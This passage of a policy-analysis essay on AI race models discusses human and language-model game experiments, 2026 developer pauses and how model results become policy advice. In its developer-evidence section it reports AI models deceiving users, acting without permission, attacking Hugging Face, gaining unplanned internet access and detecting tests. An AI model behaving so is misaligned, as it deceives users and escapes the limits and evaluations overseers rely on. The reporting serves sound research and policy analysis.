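However, the fit requires very weak imitation. At the best-fitting setting, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own with a probability of 62 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Players also switch to a random strategy 5 percent of the time. If people picked among the four strategies at random, they would choose Unsafe in half of all rounds, because swapping Safe and Unsafe in every strategy gives the same four strategies. The observed rates of 56 to 64 percent aren't far from that. So the four strategies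 are a reasonable summary of how people might react, but the fit is weak evidence that people choose among them based on payoffs.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which puts language models in the same game. Seven models each played two-company races against a copy of themselves. The models were GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these are small and cheap, although the paper's title calls them "frontier".

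Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4 nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the 56 percent for people, and the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The next table compares the available figures for each level of risk with the evolutionary prediction and with people's choices from the second round on.

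| Share of unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong imitation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to what a calculating player would do. It chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it also rarely chose Unsafe at the middle level. These choices produced roughly the best joint outcome at each level of risk, but they were a poor imitation of people, who barely reacted to the risk.

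Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 human and artificial players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two and 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people, yet 52 percent of its races fitted none of the patterns. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5 nano's.

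Some of the difference in diversity comes from the experiment's design. The human sample was 340 different people, whereas each model was a single system that played 60 times. People also played against rivals unlike themselves, while each model played only against copies of itself. It would be fairer to compare the people with a mixed group of models playing each other. The result still matters for researchers who run one model many times and treat its answers as those of a population.

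A language model may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, about the rules and the state of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When they gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent. The test didn't cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the race much better.

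### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, respectively.

These races can't show whether having fewer companies is safer, because changing the number of companies also changes each one's payoffs. The companies share 4 points a round in proportion to their speed, and each safe company loses 1 point a round. If all of them are safe, each earns 0.33 points a round when there are three, nothing when there are four and −0.2 when there are five. A cleaner test would add companies while keeping each one's round payoffs the same, for example by enlarging the market.

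The effect of falling behind was no clearer here. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of rounds when last and 20 percent when leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe in 50 percent of rounds when last and 63 percent when leading. GPT-5.4 nano's behavior varied little with its position.

### Can models stand in for people?

When language models play this race, their average rate of unsafe play ranges from 17 to 83 percent, depending on the model. It also depends on how the prompt describes the player. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very risk-loving raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, actual attitudes to risk made almost no difference. Simulated participants are cheap and available in any number, but someone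 who used them to test a proposed speed limit could get almost any result by choosing the model and the prompt.

Work on other games suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI races. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that language models divide money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in prisoner's dilemmas. It argues that models are reliable stand-ins for people only where people's choices are close to fully rational. People's choices in the race experiment were far from fully rational.

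More capable language models won't necessarily be better substitutes for human participants. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed opponents whose habits an attentive player could exploit. The strongest models won more often than people, apparently because they kept track of the opponent's habits in more detail. That skill would be useful in an AI system advising a company in a real race, but it makes the models less suitable as substitutes for people.

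Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested decision models, a newer type of system that gives a probability for each available option instead of writing an answer. They compared ten decision models and eight language models with people in a spending survey, several economic games and a real job application. In all three settings, the best decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did. In the job study, people moved gradually from one job to the other as the pay gap changed, while language models switched abruptly. However, the language models were better at picking the most typical answer in the economic games. Neither type has yet been shown to reproduce how two people react to each other over a long race, which a simulation of AI developers would need.

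### From a paid game to an AI company

The human experiment also differs from a real AI race. A £2 prize is tiny compared with what AI companies compete for, and larger stakes might lead players to calculate more carefully. The participants were also individuals deciding within two minutes. In a company, lawyers, safety staff and a board might restrain a reckless manager, but investors and employees might push for speed.

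In the game, a disaster could harm only a winner. In most models of a race to transformative AI, a disaster harms everyone, so even a company that expects to lose has a reason to be careful. The experiment therefore can't show how people would weigh a danger to others. It also assumed that unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. The size of that speed advantage in real AI development is one of the main things an adviser would want to know.

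List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, defends laboratory work but warns policymakers against treating its results as interchangeable with evidence from real markets. In one of his examples, people in a laboratory study give much more to others when giving becomes cheaper, but a government may not be able to use this result to predict the effect of a tax break on donations. People also care more about how they appear to others when they know someone is watching. In the race, the buttons carried the words "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", which may have made some participants more cautious than a real manager whose options carry no such labels.

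Experimental economists have a standard reply, which Chris Starmer called "blame the theory", to the complaint that laboratory experiments are artificial. The experiments are artificial because the theory they test is artificial. On this view, if a theory of how people choose fails in a simple game that matches its assumptions, its defenders should repair it before applying it to anything more complicated, and the burden is on them to explain why it would work better in a boardroom.

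Mayo (2008), in *Some Methodological Issues in Experimental Economics*, thinks this places too much of the burden on the critic. A laboratory result doesn't necessarily carry over just because nobody can say exactly why it wouldn't. The critic only has to point to a known type of flaw, and the experimenter then has to address it. Starmer himself thought both camps were too defensive, since experimenters had tried to defuse objections and theorists had insulated their theories from experiments.

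The philosopher Francesco Guala went further, arguing that economic experiments don't test theories of the outside world but show which models might be worth comparing with evidence from it. Jones (2007), in *Against Applicability*, objected that the same standard would rule out much of physics, where cosmologists apply results from particle accelerators directly to the early universe. He argued that experimenters need to control only the few influences strong enough to matter.

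For AI races, nobody has established which influences those are. The reply still counts against the assumption that developers respond sharply to a change in risk. People who knew the rules and could see their own risk on the screen didn't become more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent. Advice that relies on this assumption therefore needs its own evidence that companies respond that way. A theorist who expects companies to calculate better than Prolific participants could test that by running the same race with experienced managers who decide in teams and play for much larger prizes.

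## Evidence from how developers and states behave

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back part of their work in the second half of 2026 while competing closely with each other. Their conduct is relevant to several assumptions that determined the models' results: how close the leaders are, whether rivals can see each other's progress, what developers give up for safety, whether any developer slows down alone, and whether the winner takes everything. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose.

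### How close the leaders are

Two American companies lead the field, and Alberto doubts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the others will catch up. Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI ability into one index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 points, 5 more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead equalled roughly four months of progress. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had about tied it. A lead that closes this quickly mostly reflects release dates. Both companies also have stronger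 unreleased models, so the real gap could be wider or run the other way.

Under the 2013 rule, two developers that know they are evenly matched drop nearly all their precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were close all autumn, yet each held back a major training run. This is evidence against the assumption that the best performer always wins. But the companies could also have held back if neither knew how far along the other was, or if they lost little by doing so.

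The gap also matters for advice to reduce the number of developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are level in the lead and the rest are some months behind, so probably only a merger between those two would change the competition for the lead.

### What rivals can see

Anyone can test a released model within days, but unreleased models are much harder to assess. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

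The closest outside look at a leading company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could speed up other developers. Even Cotra, a colleague of the investigators, had to work from the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

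So outsiders have METR's judgement without most of the grounds for it. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals don't already know what was redacted and would gain from learning it. Stafford and colleagues worried about this kind of leak. An inspector can report a conclusion and withhold the evidence, but then everyone else has to trust the inspector.

A shared measure of progress would help, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own results. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. In *ModelTalk*, an episode of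 the podcast ChinaTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

Companies do announce when they slow down, though not always with full details. In August OpenAI did not answer questions about when its slowdown had begun or would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. But companies have good reason to announce a slowdown and no reason to reveal that they have secretly continued. An agreement to slow down needs rivals to notice secret development, and the events of 2026 offer almost no evidence on how long that would take.

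### What safety costs

OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models' reasoning needs 20 percent more computing power, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). If everything a developer did needed that much more computing power, and the developer couldn't get more chips, it would do about 17 percent less work. This would slow the developer only modestly, given how little even a halved research share delays a developer in Gan's scenario.

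In a rare before-and-after comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot reported that removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (The Next Web, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement in that skill. Hacking was the ability that Moonshot wanted to reduce, so this isn't quite the trade-off in the economic race models. The model doesn't seem to have lost much else, since by 3 December it led one general index of models that anyone can download (Sebastian Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

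The safe choice is sometimes also the profitable one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman treated this as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. A race model that assigns a single cost to safety treats cases like this one, where the cost is close to zero, the same as halts in training, which OpenAI says had a real competitive cost, though it has not quantified it.

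Investors didn't obviously mind Anthropic's delay, though its share price is poor evidence of what they thought. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but a major stock index added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy.

### Who slows down alone

The employees who signed the July petition wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", but two companies have since slowed unilaterally.

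| Company and date | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and its largest planned training run | Its agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face, and its next model might pass a danger threshold for hacking |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
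| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed bad news about its own systems. The main models of racing and pausing cannot explain this, because the developers in them know the hazard from the start. A model in which developers learn about the danger from accidents would fit OpenAI better. In such a model, a lucky run without accidents could keep every developer racing.

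OpenAI's pauses also ended. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told it that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Around half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. The article also reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This written policy makes OpenAI's restraint conditional on its competitors' behavior, which could either sustain that restraint or weaken it.

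Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, sets back progress by less than six weeks because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and recovers some of the lost progress, as UA.News noted in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modeled the pause with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

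Anthropic also made a change that got less attention. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. This wait matters more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if it continued throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

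Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar answer. They find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their agreement with Lifland adds little evidence, since both calculations use the AI Futures Project's model.

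All of these delays are far shorter than the slowdowns that the race models recommend. Gan's shared rule lengthens the takeoff period by 51 months, and Amodei has written of the value of an extra year or two. The pauses of 2026 show that a company will slow down alone when the delay is days or weeks, but they are very weak evidence about what it would do if the delay were years.

### One delay, several explanations

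At least four accounts of Anthropic's delay are plausible, and each suits a different model.

Anthropic may think the danger is so great that it should wait whatever its rivals do, as in the region of Roussel and colleagues' model where both states pause. Or it may have felt far enough ahead to take more care, like the leader in the 2013 model when capabilities are public. Mowshowitz argued this autumn that Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear lead and that it could respond to OpenAI's restraint by holding back its own next models. However, OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index until 9 November.

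The timing is also consistent with Anthropic responding to OpenAI's restraint by showing restraint itself. Anthropic stated in the registration document for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" decided on the delay, so it probably decided after OpenAI's August pause and perhaps after the September one. But Anthropic did not hold back products in the way Mowshowitz suggested, and released Fable 5.2 two weeks after the filing.

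Finally, the delay may be a matter of scheduling. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new run begin. The post still accepts that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a registration document carries legal risk.

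Anthropic's decision in January could help distinguish between these accounts. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The table shows what each account predicts Anthropic will do in two situations if it still hasn't met its own standard by January.

| Why Anthropic waited | A rival has overtaken it, but keeps its own safety limits | A rival has dropped its safety limits, but is still behind |
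|---|---|---|
| The danger is too great | Extends the delay | Extends the delay |
| It could afford to | Starts training | Extends the delay |
| Rivals were holding back too | Extends the delay | Starts training |
| The delay suited its schedule | Starts training | Starts training |

In practice, the result will be less clear, since a rival might do both or neither. The test also requires someone to record when training starts and whether the standard has been met, which Anthropic alone currently decides. Evaluators working inside the company could keep this record, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given them the full access they promised.

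A fifth account is harder to separate from the first. The registration document gave protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as the reason for the delay. A thief who copied the weights would hand Anthropic's work to a competitor, so even a company that cared only about winning would want them secure. If Anthropic starts training as soon as the weights are secure, with the alignment work unfinished, self-protection is the more likely motive.

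### What the historical cases can establish

Modellers often look to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany gave up on building a bomb at industrial scale in 1942, but the Allies had no firm evidence of this until late 1944, so they kept racing for more than two years after their rival had dropped out.

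In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that learns its rival has stopped will also stop, once the danger is high enough. The American atomic bomb project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he left at that point, and hardly any of his colleagues did the same. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union. A model with two players and one fixed prize can't represent a race in which the opponent changes partway through.

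The Soviet biological weapons programme is the standard example of cheating. The United States renounced such weapons unilaterally in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected cheating but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist from the programme defected. That was 14 years after the treaty came into force, longer than the nine years of concealment that pacing could survive in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

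This case counts against the idea that one side's restraint reliably leads the other to show restraint too. Some of those who worked on the Soviet programme also wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating, so the distrust was mutual. But the case doesn't show that unilateral restraint is foolish. American officials thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so they gave up almost nothing by stopping.

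Cases like these can show that something is possible, and one clear case is enough to refute a claim that states never or always do a certain thing, but they can't show how often it happens. People remember these two because they were dramatic, while races that petered out and treaties that both sides quietly kept get less attention. AI development also differs physically, because a germ laboratory fits inside an ordinary building, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that satellites can photograph. But an algorithm that makes the same data centre twice as productive would be as easy to hide as a Soviet germ laboratory.

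### Is there a decisive advantage to win?

So far no AI company has taken the whole market. Different companies have led at different times, and Anthropic and OpenAI both earn large revenues, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. People who expect a winner-takes-all race mostly mean that one state's AI will become so capable that the other state can no longer resist it, which hasn't happened yet.

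Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that automated researchers would compress decades of technical progress into a few years, and that the state that had them first would outclass its rivals as completely as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq in 1991. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give that state time to make its AI safe. Similar views are common in government. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of the worry and opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

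In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the whole case for racing. They question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely, and leaves too little time for safety research to work. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose the race permanently would have a reason to attack or sabotage its rival before that happened. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk.

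Other researchers study the effects of describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this language can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like defeat and cooperation look naive. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of such an effort could help bring it about.

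In the race models, this is a dispute about enmity, and the outcome depends on the enmity leaders feel, whether or not the facts justify it. If two equal states know each other's capabilities, decisiveness is 10, and each believes defeat would be 80 percent as bad as a disaster, both choose a safety of 0.25. If each believes defeat would be 40 percent as bad, both choose 0.5, and the disaster risk falls from 75 to 50 percent. Persuading both governments that defeat would be survivable would make the race safer even if it weren't true, while a false belief in a decisive advantage would make it more dangerous. The Manhattan Project ran for two years on the false belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb.

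China's conduct is ambiguous. Moonshot published the weights of its best model in November, which a state trying to keep a decisive technology to itself would be unlikely to allow. But Moonshot trails the leading developers and may be giving its model away to win users, and company releases would not reveal a secret state project. Chinese state media denounced Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back and exclude it from AI governance. That objection is about who sets the terms, and it does not show whether China would slow down under terms it had helped to write.

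The four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs are awkward for both sides. The monopoly didn't prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner's side can answer that the early bombs were few, while superintelligent AI could improve itself and every other weapon.

METR's finding gives this answer some support, because it means AI already speeds up the research of the company that owns it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. But faster research at one company doesn't by itself widen the gap between companies. In Sytsma's model of competing blocs, the important quantity is how much of the speed-up stays with the leader. OpenAI quickly drew level again in November, which suggests that not much has stayed with the leader so far, at least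 between these two companies.

The American lead over China is a better test, if researchers measure it in capability as well as in time. A nine-month lead equals about 10 points on Epoch's index at the old pace of 14 points a year, and about 21 points if both countries progress twice as fast. The gap in capability could therefore grow even while the lag stays at nine months. A gap in points that kept growing through 2027, even after allowing for the faster pace, would support those who expect leads to compound. If the lag held steady or shrank, that would support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

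## Turning checked models into policy advice

Few officials read the proofs behind a race model. They are more likely to see a press release, an abstract or a sentence in another report, and each of these can leave out the conditions under which the result holds.

### More firms, more risk

The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) publicised a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Its article quotes Dziuda: "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". The article gives two starting assumptions, that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might bring catastrophe, but omits that the comparison between larger and smaller numbers of firms holds the industry's total resources fixed. That omission matters to a government deciding whether to admit a new firm that brings its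 own investors and chips.

Other conditions survived in the article. It suggests that giving firms more resources may improve safety, especially where there are few firms, which roughly matches the paper's condition about the critical market size. According to the article, a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed also has merit, and Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Such a project would presumably make private firms more careful only if it had a real chance of winning, a condition the article doesn't discuss.

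Bueno de Mesquita also uses the model to interpret public calls for regulation. Firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure on all of them to cut safety, but sincere fear or a wish for good publicity would lead to the same calls.

UChicago News then published nearly the same text in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, under a headline that ends "new study finds". Both articles describe the same proof and include no observations of any firm.

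### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues state in their abstract that once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough, "it becomes in each state's self-interest to impose a moratorium". That threshold depends on what the other state does. The table uses their formulas, with luck at their lower setting (*σ* = 0.1), to show how many times larger the harm from a disaster must be than the benefit of a safe victory before a state does better by pausing.

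| Situation | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, loser gets nothing | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| State that trails by 0.22, loser gets nothing | 3.66 | 16.8 |

The abstract's wording suggests the case in the right-hand column, where each state would pause regardless of what its rival does. But in most of the range where a moratorium looks attainable, a state expects to gain from pausing only if it trusts the other to pause too.

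Roussel and colleagues cite growing concern about AI to argue that this range is getting closer. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, 61 percent of Americans told a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI poses risks to humanity, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. None of this measures the ratio in the model, which is the harm from a disaster divided by the benefit of winning. People may worry more because they think a disaster is more likely, but the model fixes that probability at 15 percent. Governments may also have come to value winning more. The official steps the paper lists all date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked one of them, an executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

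The paper notes in a footnote, but not in the abstract, that self-interest may not be enough, because states also need a way to verify an agreement.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) wrote *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* for policymakers. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The country that develops it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of developing it. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

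A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better odds and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* exceeds the gain, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the countries face a coordination problem. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20 and mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country. Accelerating alone is worth 70 if *c* is 10, but 50 if *c* is 30.

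The report's title mentions only one of these two games. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter for policy readers, was more balanced. It said the dilemma "could" happen, but that the United States and China might instead decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. But the model contains no estimates of *A*, *B*, *c* or *x*, so an official can't use it to determine which game the two countries are playing.

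Abraham and colleagues' model, which they call "mathematically neutral", treats the two countries alike, but its assumptions favour some policies over others. Both countries lose *c* whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one wins. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore can't reduce the danger by being careful, and mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large *c* is. This assumption is why, in all of their games, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, and it is a large part of their case for verification.

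If instead only an accelerated winner causes harm, the same numbers make the game a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 26.7, and both outcomes are equilibria when *c* is between 26.7 and 80. Above 80, each country does better on the baseline even if its rival accelerates. The original assumption suits accidents during hurried testing, which can happen to the loser too, while the alternative suits a danger that comes only from the first finished system. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work let the cost depend on what both countries do.

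They also extend the model over time. AGI may not arrive in a given round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from less advanced AI. If the expected wait is long, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint, provided that mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual acceleration. In the 2019 evolutionary model, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each. With returns like those, a longer wait would make restraint harder to sustain.

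A second RAND model also leaves room for cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for it.

### Citing the 2013 results

The 2013 paper's claims about information and the number of teams have circulated the longest. Abraham and colleagues call the paper foundational and write that its model demonstrates that "certain interventions decrease disaster risk", but they don't specify which interventions or under what conditions. They also describe the model's teams as countries.

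*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the 2013 paper found public information to be the more dangerous scenario. It then adds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart. This effect already makes public information the safer scenario in parts of the 2013 model.

Roussel and colleagues use both claims to predict that, if they extended their model, more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain and more uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. They leave both extensions for future work, but simple versions can be calculated, again with *σ* at 0.1 and the loser receiving nothing. With five equal states instead of two, a mutual pause is stable only if a disaster is at least 3.14 times as bad as a safe victory is good, up from 1.59. If one of two states leads by 0.22 and neither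 knows which, the threshold is 0.57, compared with 3.66 if both know.

Both predictions hold in these cases, so citing a result without its conditions doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion, but a reader has to do the calculation to know whether the conclusion is right.

### Chameleon models

Pfleiderer (2014) describes the same problem in finance in *Camaleones*, the Spanish version of an essay later published in English in *Economica*. A theorist builds what he calls a bookshelf model, which shows only what follows from certain assumptions. Other people then write that the theorist "shows that X", and readers start to treat X as a fact about the world. If a sceptic challenges the assumptions, defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it ("innocent until proven guilty", in the English passage that Foss (2014) reproduces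 in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*). Pfleiderer calls a model used in this way a chameleon. Its users present it as a description of the world when they want to draw policy from it, and as a mere exercise when somebody questions it.

Pfleiderer warns that a skilled theorist can choose assumptions to produce almost any result. As an example, he invents a model in which banks borrow in complicated ways because the complexity keeps their managers too busy to cheat. The model is consistent and could in principle be tested, but nobody who knows banks would believe it. He proposes filtering models before using them, by asking whether their assumptions fit what is already known and whether the models leave out anything important. He sees no real alternative to using models.

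Pfleiderer's filter would immediately rule out some advice about AI races, such as keeping developers ignorant of their own capability, which is the safest scenario in the 2013 model. The filter is less useful where informed people disagree, for example about whether the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. He admits that it has no formal criteria and depends on judgement.

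Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously against data wherever possible instead of rejecting them in advance. They work in macroeconomics, which has long records of output and prices. Their advice suits some predictions of race models, such as whether companies test less when a rival is close. An adviser has to rely on the filter alone for predictions about how often races end in catastrophe, because nobody can test them.

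Critics of economists' work on advanced AI argue more broadly that the assumptions most likely to fail are so basic that nobody lists them. Economic models usually assume that the players are separate and countable, that owners keep their property and that people's preferences are their own. Advanced AI systems might copy themselves or merge, own things, pursue their own goals and change what people want. Race models share many of these assumptions. In them, the number of developers is fixed, the winner keeps the prize and the AI makes no choices.

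These critics imagine an analysis that rests on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, which leaves a 0.6 percent chance that all ten are right. The calculation treats the assumptions as independent and any single failure as fatal to the conclusion, so it understates the reliability of narrow advice. A proposal to share safety test results next year depends on few of the ten assumptions, while a forecast of who will control the economy after the race depends on nearly all of them. The critics accept narrow models with clearly stated limits but object when economists present the results as forecasts of the whole future.

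### What advice without a model assumes

Policy advice given without a model still relies on assumptions. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026, without a formal model, that deterrence can't prevent a race to AGI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that quotes him, turns the argument into a small game. If both countries pause, each gets 0. A country that builds AGI alone loses control of it with probability *q*. It gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't. The expected payoff from building alone is therefore (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*).

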